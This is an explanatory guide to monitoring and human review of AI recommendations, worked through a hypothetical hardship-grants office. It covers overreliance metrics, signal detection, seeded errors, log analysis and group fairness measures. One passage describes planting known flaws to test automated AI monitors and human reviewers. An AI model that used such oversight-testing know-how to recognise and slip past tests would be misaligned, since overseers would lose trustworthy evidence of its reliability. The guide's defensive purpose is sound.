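# Monitoring, human review and governance metrics for AI: managing overreliance, broken trust and biased decisions

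## The three risks and the three safeguards

Organisations use artificial intelligence to advise on, and sometimes make, decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, which job applicant gets an interview and whether a bank lends. The systems make mistakes, and the people who work with them can misjudge when to believe them. The three risks covered here are overreliance, broken trust and biased decisions. Organisations mostly rely on three safeguards against them: they monitor the system while it is in use, have a person check its output or stand ready to stop it (in some cases because the law requires it), and track metrics that should show whether the risks are under control.

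To illustrate the terms, suppose a town office gives one-off hardship grants to residents who cannot pay for rent, heating or a replacement cooker. It receives 1,000 applications a month. For each one, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces a recommendation to approve or refuse, with a paragraph of reasons. One of ten officials then makes the final decision. The company that supplies the model is the *provider*, and the office is the *deployer*. Each official handles 100 applications a month. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, each official will see about five wrong ones.

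To judge whether an output or a decision is right, someone has to score it against the correct answer, called the *ground truth*. The closest thing to ground truth in this office is what a panel of experienced officials would decide from the full file without seeing the model's recommendation. Even they could honestly disagree in some cases, such as when a rule depends on "exceptional hardship". For tasks of this kind, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises organisations to give staff criteria for what counts as a good decision (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

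### Overreliance and under-reliance

An applicant who lost her job in the spring received a single insurance payout of £1,800 in March. In its reasons, the model counts the payout as monthly income, and it recommends refusing her a grant. The bank statement in the file shows only one payment, but the official reads the reasons, finds them sensible and refuses the grant. This is *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI output that the person could have rejected.

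*Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct output. For example, the model correctly recommends a grant for a roofer with irregular earnings, but an official who has never liked the software refuses it. This harms the applicant as much as a wrong refusal by the model would. An office that worried only about overreliance could eliminate it by ignoring the model, but would then lose 950 correct recommendations a month.

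The words "when the person could have rejected it" exclude cases where the person was not allowed to reject the output. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An adviser who is prohibited from changing a category is not overrelying on the algorithm, and teaching that adviser to be more sceptical would not stop wrong categories from going through.

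*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to not look for such evidence at all. It is one cause of overreliance. Officials with no special regard for computers may also over-rely on them because they have too many files to review, or because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

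### Why the errors are hard to notice

The worry is decades older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial plants and aircraft cockpits may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore keeps the hardest part of the job but gets less practice at it. Manual skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it and finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would not have.

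In the grants office, an official who spent ten years assessing files from scratch may see at once that a payout is not a wage. A colleague who joined after the office began using the model has mostly read the model's reasons, and has had far fewer chances to learn to recognize a misread bank statement.

Rare faults are also hard to watch for. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. Operators also stop watching a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Nineteen in twenty of the office's recommendations are right, so most careful checks find no error.

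Not all of the 1983 argument carries over to office work. Its most severe claim is that the human monitor has an impossible task, because the computer takes more into account, and faster, than anyone can follow in real time. But a hardship file, unlike a reactor, can wait while the official redoes the whole assessment. The main obstacle seems to be the time this takes, which is about as long as the assessment would have taken without the model. The office presumably wanted the model to save that time.

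Bainbridge also held that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Language models do badly by this standard, because their wrong recommendations are as fluent and orderly as their right ones. A reader who takes good prose as a sign of care, which is reasonable with human colleagues, gets no warning from it. The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they are excellent at some difficult tasks but unreliable at some simpler ones. An official who has seen the model sort out a complicated tenancy history will not expect it to get a date wrong.

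Then there is guessing. A model that lacks a fact can leave a gap, which is easy to notice, or supply something plausible, which is not. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

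The rate excludes correct answers, so it describes what a model does when it cannot answer correctly. It varies widely between leading models. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon it was 11% in October, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, as the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Artificial Analysis' leaderboard also lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so a deployer's choice of setting may matter as well as its choice of model.

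The rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and has a rate of 59% answers 177 of the other 300 incorrectly and gives a partial answer or none to 123. It is therefore wrong on 17.7% of all questions. A model that gets only 600 right but has a rate of 4% gives 16 false answers. For an office where a person checks the output, the second model could well be the safer purchase.

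Artificial Analysis (2025) traced the habit to tests that reward correct answers but don't penalize wrong ones, which gives both models and the labs that train them an incentive to attempt everything. The test measures recall of facts, while a grant recommendation depends mostly on the documents in the file, so none of these rates is an estimate of the grants office's error rate. The figures are most relevant when something is missing from the file, such as a payslip.

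### Trust that does not match reliability

*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's actual reliability. An average accuracy figure can easily lead people to trust a system too much in some cases. Suppose 800 of the month's applicants live on wages, pensions or benefits, and the model is wrong about 10 of them. The other 200 are self-employed, and it is wrong about 40. Its accuracy is 95% overall, but nearly 99% for the first group and only 80% for the second. An official who relies on the overall figure will trust the model far too much when assessing a self-employed applicant.

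One remedy is for the system to flag its own doubtful cases. In the EDPS's example, when income records conflict with what a welfare applicant declared, the eligibility system should alert a person and, if necessary, hand over the decision. The EDPS also warns that automated systems often cannot reliably judge their own limits. If so, a missing alert is weak evidence that a recommendation is sound.

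Trust can also collapse after a failure. A local newspaper reports that the office refused a family whose heating had broken down, because the model misread a letter. For weeks afterwards the officials second-guess every recommendation and reject correct ones that they would earlier have accepted, even though the model is as reliable as it was the month before.

Too little trust may not be safer than too much. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their workload. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where the operators went back to running the process by hand at night unless a manager stayed to watch them.

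Distrust can be warranted. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. In its account, pilots came to distrust the software, but poor transparency and inadequate training left them hesitating or struggling to override it, and two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019. Better calibration would not have solved this problem, because the pilots were right to distrust the software but lacked the means to act on that distrust.

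Applicants can lose trust too. Bengio and colleagues list malfunctions among the things that can erode trust in AI and hinder its adoption. A resident who has heard that "the computer" refuses people may not apply.

### Bias from the model, the reviewer or both

Here, a decision process is biased when it treats one group of people worse than another for reasons the rules do not recognise. The bias can come from the model. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted pupils' grades according to their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that this disproportionately affected students from disadvantaged backgrounds. A hardship model could become biased in a similar way if its provider trained it on years of decisions by an office that had been harsh towards one part of town.

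Bias can also come from the reviewer. An official may read one applicant's account of a lost job with sympathy and ask the next applicant for proof, whatever the model recommends.

The combination is harder to detect. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants who all deserve a grant. The model wrongly recommends refusal for 10 people in each group. The officials catch 8 of the errors in group A and 3 in group B, perhaps because they find group A's circumstances more familiar. This leaves 2 wrongful refusals in group A and 7 in group B. An audit of the model alone would find no difference between the groups, and every change the officials made was correct.

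A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by the EDPS, found little support for the hope that reviewers will filter out a model's bias. The researchers ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, using one AI system designed to mitigate bias and one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An official whose manager is anxious about the grants budget might similarly put the budget first.

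### What each safeguard can detect

The grants office has a *human in the loop* because a person approves or changes each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches the system and steps in only when needed. The office would move to that arrangement if the model paid grants under £100 automatically while a supervisor monitored the queue and could halt payments.

The boundary is less firm in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. When a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS therefore advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat it as if it operated on its own.

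Of the three safeguards, only human review can catch the misread insurance payout before the refusal letter goes out. Reviewers often miss such errors, and even a very good one works on one file at a time. In an average month, an official handles 20 self-employed applicants and receives wrong recommendations for four of them. That could look like bad luck, and the official knows only about the errors he or she catches. Across the whole office, the recommendations are wrong in 40 of the 200 self-employed applicants' files and 10 of the other 800, a difference too large to put down to chance.

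*Continuous monitoring* is repeated measurement of a system, its users and its results after deployment. Each month the office might draw a sample of files, have the panel decide them afresh, and compare its answers with both the model's recommendations and the officials' decisions. It needs both comparisons because the gap between groups A and B appears only in the officials' decisions.

The measurement has to be repeated because of *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. For example, a rent rise can bring in new kinds of applicant, or the provider can replace the model. A replacement can change a great deal at once. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, on an older set of questions whose results are not comparable with the November figures. This was an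 improvement, but officials would still have had checking habits they formed while using the earlier model.

The EDPS points out that reviewers who monitor by sample see decisions only after they have taken effect, and may miss errors outside the sample. The woman with the insurance payout would get her grant weeks after she needed it, and only if the sample included her.

Monitoring also doesn't oblige anyone to act, even when a report shows a 20% error rate for self-employed applicants. A *governance metric* is a tracked figure with an owner, a threshold and an action that follows when the figure crosses the threshold. The office could track the share of sampled recommendations for self-employed applicants that the panel finds wrong, make the head of grants responsible for it, and set the threshold at 10%. An error rate of 20% would exceed that threshold, so officials would assess self-employed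 applicants without the model until the provider corrected the fault. If the office applied the same threshold to all applicants together, the error rate would be only 5%, and the head of grants would have no reason to act.

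## Measuring overreliance

Overreliance and under-reliance each need their own rate:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose the grants office has a bad month, and 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong instead of the usual 50. The officials respond like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
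|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The overreliance rate is 60% and the under-reliance rate is 5%. Each recommendation is a yes or no, so rejecting a right one always produces a wrong decision. The final decisions therefore contain 105 errors, 60 from accepting wrong recommendations and 45 from rejecting right ones, while the model alone would have made 100. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and this office's human review does not meet that standard.

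The figure managers are most likely to see is the agreement rate, which is 91.5%. It depends only on how many recommendations the officials rejected, 85, and not on which ones. The final decisions would contain 15 errors if all 85 rejected recommendations had been wrong, and 185 if all 85 had been right. The rate looks healthy in both cases, because the model is right 90% of the time and the officials seem to object about as often as they should. The override rate, 8.5%, has the same defect because it is 100% minus the agreement rate.

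Review reduces the number of errors only when officials reject more wrong outputs than right ones. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs to catch and more right ones to spoil. In a normal month, with 50 wrong recommendations, officials with the same two rates would accept 30 wrong ones and reject about 48 right ones. That makes 78 errors, against the model's 50. (All this treats errors as equally bad. An office that thinks a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful grant should calculate the rates separately for "approve" and "refuse" recommendations.)

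In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis note that neither figure shows whether the person was right to agree or switch.

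Asking people how much they rely on the system is not a good substitute for measuring their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed the system's recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

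An overreliance rate of 60% leaves open whether the model misled the officials or merely repeated mistakes they would have made anyway. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had each person answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculated two ratios from the rest:

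relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose the officials in the bad month had recorded first answers. On the 100 files with wrong recommendations, their first answer was right 70 times. They kept it 40 times and gave it up 30 times, so their relative self-reliance is 40/70, or 57%. On the other 30 files, their first answer already had the same error as the recommendation. So the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in only half of the 60 accepted errors.

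On the 900 files with right recommendations, the officials' first answer was wrong 100 times and they corrected it 55 times, which gives a relative AI reliance of 55%. Without the model they would have made 30 + 100 = 130 errors. With it they made 105, which was still more than the model made alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either alone, so this office's reliance was not appropriate.

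Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI's advice came without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, meaning that people kept a right first answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance was 30%, meaning that they kept a wrong first answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right. They were mostly sticking to their first answer, whether or not it was right, and unaided they were right only about 55% of the time on a task where guessing gets 50%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well, which seems too generous.

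When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and self-reliance hardly changed, which suggests that people could to some extent tell right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a worse trade-off with example-based explanations, which raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance compared with feature-based ones. A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them. Overreliance was therefore about 60%, as in the grants office.

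Asking for a first answer takes time, and an official who has already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from one who has not. The office could ask for first answers on a small sample of files, but the results might make its everyday work look better than it is. There is also little evidence about professionals, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

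### Spotting errors and being willing to object

Two officials can have the same overreliance rate even though one does not notice the AI's errors and the other suspects them but objects only when certain. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal-detection theory, a framework from psychology, to distinguish these cases. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can detect errors, and *response bias* is how readily the person reports one, given the same apparent evidence.

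The standard model imagines that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Impressions of right outputs form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong outputs form another, further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes some threshold, c. With H for the share of wrong outputs rejected and F for the share of right outputs rejected,

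d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (any spreadsheet will do this). A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all. A positive c means reluctance to object.

For the grants office in its bad month, H is 40% and F is 5%, which gives d′ = −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39 and c = 0.95. The officials therefore have some ability to spot errors but are reluctant to reject recommendations. If a manager told them to be more sceptical, and they lowered their threshold until they caught 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, they would also reject about 174 right ones, assuming their sensitivity stayed the same. Total errors would rise from 105 to 204. If the office instead improved their sensitivity, for example by putting the bank statement next to the model's summary of it, they might catch 70 wrong recommendations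 while still rejecting only 45 right ones. That would leave 75 errors, fewer than the 100 the model makes alone.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, officials with a d′ of 1.39 would do best by objecting less often. At the ideal threshold, they would catch about 19 errors and reject about 10 right recommendations, leaving roughly 91 wrong decisions in total. Their overreliance rate would be 81%. A low overreliance rate is therefore not always worth pursuing, although an office that cares more about wrongful refusals has good reason to accept extra errors in the other direction.

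Accuracy figures can miss a shift in the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two ways of presenting AI help can produce equally accurate decisions while leading people to demand different amounts of evidence, and it found that expertise did not protect people from this effect. Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before counting what reviewers caught and missed.

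### Planting known errors

All of these measures need a reasonable number of outputs that someone has confirmed are wrong. In a normal month, a random sample of 100 files contains about five wrong recommendations. To find 50, the panel of experienced officials would have to redo the entire month's work. A *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among real cases, avoids this rework because the office knows the right answer in advance.

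Suppose the office plants 50 wrong recommendations and the officials catch 20, or 40%. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true catch rate:

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

With p = 0.4, n = 50 and k = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%. This is narrow enough to show that the officials miss many of the errors, but too wide to detect a modest improvement next quarter. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take some 370 seeded errors. The sample is also too small to rank staff. If the 50 errors are split evenly among ten officials, each sees five, and the interval for someone who catches two runs from 12% to 77%.

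Airport X-ray systems have for years projected images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real luggage and recorded whether the screener reacts. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. With about 100 tests per screener, reliability (the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance) was 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. The paper recommends at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests per screener, depending on the half-year.

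The airport aimed to put a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the grants office would plant 29 errors a month and take almost three years to give each official 100. The number may not transfer exactly from bags to files, but a small office should probably use seeded errors to judge its review process rather than individual reviewers.

The airport data can also be compared with performance on real items, which is possible in few other fields. Auditors regularly tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners who did better on the projected images were more likely to catch them. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items. Some projected images look artificial, and scores rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had learned to recognise the images. Seeded errors can therefore be a fair guide to whether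 review is getting better or worse, but still overstate the share of errors it catches.

In AI review the idea is mostly still a proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests planting flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring the share that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. Apollo has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but it knew of no published test of the human reviewers. The report cites airports as a precedent, along with US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. It also warns that reviewers who suspect a test behave differently, which would inflate the results.

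Planting errors takes staff time. If each file takes 20 minutes to review, 50 fictional applications take up nearly 17 hours that could have gone to real applicants. Someone also has to write the fictional applications well. The best source is probably the errors the panel has already found in real files, such as the insurance payout counted as income, with names and details changed. The test still covers only the kinds of mistake the office already knows about.

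The office can plant an error in an invented applicant's file, where missing it harms nobody, or it can alter the recommendation on a real person's file. Altering a real file is more realistic, but one software fault could send a family a refusal that the office wrote on purpose. If the office alters real files at all, the system has to intercept the decision before it takes effect and return the file for a fresh assessment. Airports use a similar safeguard when a screener reports a fictional threat. The system reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without it.

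Staff deserve to know that some files contain seeded errors, but not which ones. The screeners in the airport study knew that the system was monitoring them. Officials who find out by accident might well conclude that management is trying to trap them, and they would be right if management imposed sanctions based on only five files each.

Finally, seeding errors changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Airports project threats partly to keep screeners alert to something that rarely occurs. Fifty seeded errors in a normal month would double the number of wrong recommendations that the officials see. They might then check more carefully, which is welcome, but they might also come to distrust a model that is more accurate than it appears. Seeding at a lower rate over more months avoids most of this. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume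 that a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no projection. An official who flags a file and learns that it was not a test could make the same mistake.

### What the logs can show

Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. The software logs most offices already have fall somewhere between the two. They can often show that nobody reviewed a file, but not that a review was done well.

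An acceptance rate of 100% is informative. An official who accepts every recommendation for three months has seen 300 files, about 15 of them with wrong recommendations, and caught none of the errors. According to the legal site Data Protection Report (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted organisations' risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its recommendations. The law might treat such decisions as fully automated. An acceptance rate below 100% has the problem of the 85 rejections.

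Splitting the logs by outcome also helps, because an acceptable average review time can hide cursory rejections. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because the score was low. The same could happen in the grants office if staff reviewed applications carefully before approving them but refused others instantly.

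Time per case can expose the worst reviewing, such as when an official takes 20 seconds over a case with three months of bank statements to read. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that expert witnesses could examine time stamps for signs of poor attention, though they add that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review, since the official may have been on the phone. Staff who know they are being timed can also leave a file open without reading it.

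Heavy edits to an AI draft don't necessarily show that an official checked its substance. An official might soften the wording of the refusal letter and correct the applicant's name, but miss the error of counting the £1,800 payout as monthly income. The log would still record a heavily edited output. Recording whether the official changed a fact or the decision would be more useful.

The most informative of the four is probably which documents the official opened. Someone who never opened the bank statement cannot have checked the payout against it. But an official can open a document without reading it critically. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers written by an older model, GPT-4, and let them check the claims online. People became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. What people consult may also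 matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to log use of the model's paragraph of reasons separately from use of the applicant's documents.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. The quality of overrides takes little work to measure. In the bad month, the panel would have to redo only the 85 rejected files, and it would find that just 40 of the rejections (47%) were right, which would alert the office to a problem. But it would miss the 60 wrong recommendations that the officials accepted, because those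 are among the 915 files that nobody reopened.

### When no answer is correct

Some cases have no ground truth. If the panel splits over what counts as "exceptional hardship", its majority view is only one more opinion. Laux and Ruschemeier give an extreme example from the courts, where the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. Overreliance has no meaning in such cases because no output is wrong, but people can still defer to a machine. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI advice influenced moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent.

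The office can measure deference by randomising the advice. It takes 20 closed files that divided the panel, removes the names and gives all of them to each of the ten officials. For each file, five officials chosen at random see a recommendation to approve and the other five see a recommendation to refuse. The files are identical, so any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions comes from the advice:

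deference = approval rate when the advice is "approve" − approval rate when the advice is "refuse"

If officials approve 70 of the 100 cases with favourable advice and 40 of the 100 with unfavourable advice, deference is 30 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 17 to 43 points if the decisions are independent, which is only approximately true when the same officials and files recur. The files must be closed or invented so that randomly assigned advice cannot affect an applicant's rent.

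Researchers have used a similar design for tasks that have a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so anyone who always defers scores only 50%. They object that this leaves out a pressure found in real work, where people know that the system is usually right. They told their own participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For the same reason, the officials should believe they are seeing the model's ordinary recommendations. The office should explain the deception afterwards.

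Thirty points of deference is not necessarily too much, because on a hard case it can be sensible to give some weight to a second opinion from a system with a good record. The office can find out whether favourable or unfavourable advice influences officials more by having a further group decide the same files with no advice. Suppose that group approves 60% of them. Favourable advice then raises approvals by 10 points and unfavourable advice lowers them by 20, so on contested files this model's refusals would shift decisions twice as much as its approvals.

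## Measuring bias in decisions made with AI

If officials defer more to the model's refusals than to its approvals, any group that the model refuses more often will be at a particular disadvantage. To find out whether such a group exists, the office has to compare results across groups of applicants. It can do this in several ways, which can give opposite answers.

### Three measures and why they conflict

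The *impact ratio* compares how often groups get a favourable decision:

impact ratio = group's approval rate / approval rate of the most approved group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hiring software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The grants office could calculate this ratio from its ordinary records because it doesn't require ground truth about which applicants were qualified. For the same reason, the ratio cannot show whether the office treated a group unfairly or whether a smaller share of its members qualified.

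Error rates do need ground truth, because they compare people who should have received the same answer:

wrongful refusal rate = entitled applicants refused / all entitled applicants

wrongful approval rate = unentitled applicants approved / all unentitled applicants

The *error-rate gap* is the difference between two groups' rates. *Calibration by group* means that a score or decision is equally likely to be right whichever group the applicant belongs to. If 80% of the people approved in one group are entitled, then 80% of those approved in the other should be too. (This is separate from trust calibration.)

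Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the panel finds that 50 in group A and 35 in group B are entitled. The office approves 50 people in group A, 40 of whom are entitled. The table shows three ways the office could handle group B, each of which is fair by one measure.

| | Group A | Group B, same calibration | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |
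| Approved applicants who are entitled | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Entitled applicants refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| Unentitled applicants approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 13 of 65 (20%) | 15 of 65 (23%) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

When calibration is the same for both groups, approvals are equally reliable, but the office refuses entitled people in group B more than twice as often as in group A. Equal error rates remove this difference but make approvals less reliable in group B. To approve 50 people in group B, the office has to give grants to at least 15 who are not entitled.

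A little algebra shows why better software would not resolve this:

share of approvals that are right = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)w]

Here e is the share of the group that is entitled, m is the wrongful refusal rate and w is the wrongful approval rate. If two groups have the same m and w but different e, their approvals cannot be equally reliable unless w is zero. Even an office that made no mistakes would approve 50 people in one group and 35 in the other, an impact ratio of 0.70. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) concludes more generally that no system can satisfy all the measures when groups differ in how many of their members qualify.

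The office therefore has to decide which mistake matters most. For hardship grants it is probably wrongful refusal, since a family refused in error may lose its home, while a grant paid in error costs the town the price of a cooker. The office should still calculate the impact ratio, because the panel's idea of who is entitled may be biased, and measures that take the panel's answers as correct would not reveal that bias.

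### The four-fifths rule and small samples

Under the *four-fifths rule*, in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate for employment as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, which is an impact ratio below 0.8. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

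The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including this rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable under federal law for practices that unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage. The commission's plan for the change said it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, the National Law Review reported. The 0.8 figure will probably survive as a convention, so its limits still matter.

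The rule ignores sample size. Suppose the office approves 120 of 400 applicants in group A (30%) and 90 of 400 in group B (22.5%). The impact ratio is 0.75. A standard test of whether chance could explain the gap is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for everyone together. This gives z = 2.41. If both groups really had the same chance of approval, a gap at least this large would arise only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

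If the office approves 12 of 40 applicants in group A and 9 of 40 in group B, the impact ratio is again 0.75, but z is only 0.76, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 45% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.59 to 0.95 in the large sample and from 0.36 to 1.58 in the small one. Based on the small sample, the office could be treating group B far worse than group A, or rather better. Reporting this result as "no bias found" would be a mistake, and the office would do better to combine several months of decisions before judging.

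In large samples, the four-fifths rule can miss gaps that chance could hardly produce. An employer that selects 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,400 of 10,000 women passes because the ratio of the two rates is 0.85, above the threshold of 0.8. The rule is also lenient where most people succeed. If an office approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, it refuses the second group twice as often, but the ratio of approval rates is still 0.95.

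### Measuring the model, the reviewers and the result

The 120 and 90 approvals are final decisions, so they don't show where the gap came from. Suppose the model had recommended approving 110 of the 400 applicants in group A and 104 of the 400 in group B, a ratio of 0.95. In group A, the officials changed 16 recommended refusals to approvals and 6 recommended approvals to refusals. In group B, they changed 4 recommended refusals to approvals and 18 recommended approvals to refusals. They rejected 5% of the model's "approve" recommendations in group A and 17% in group B.

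Buying a different model would not help this office. But the same 0.75 could come from a biased model whose recommendations the officials pass on unchanged. In that case, retraining the officials to treat the groups alike would achieve little. The office can tell these cases apart only if it records the recommendation, the official's change and the final decision for every file, and calculates the figures for each of the three.

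Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, did this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Between April 2023 and July 2025 the recruiters could begin with a list of candidates recommended by AI, or skip it and search for themselves. For each route, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men:

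| | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, then searched | 0.85 |
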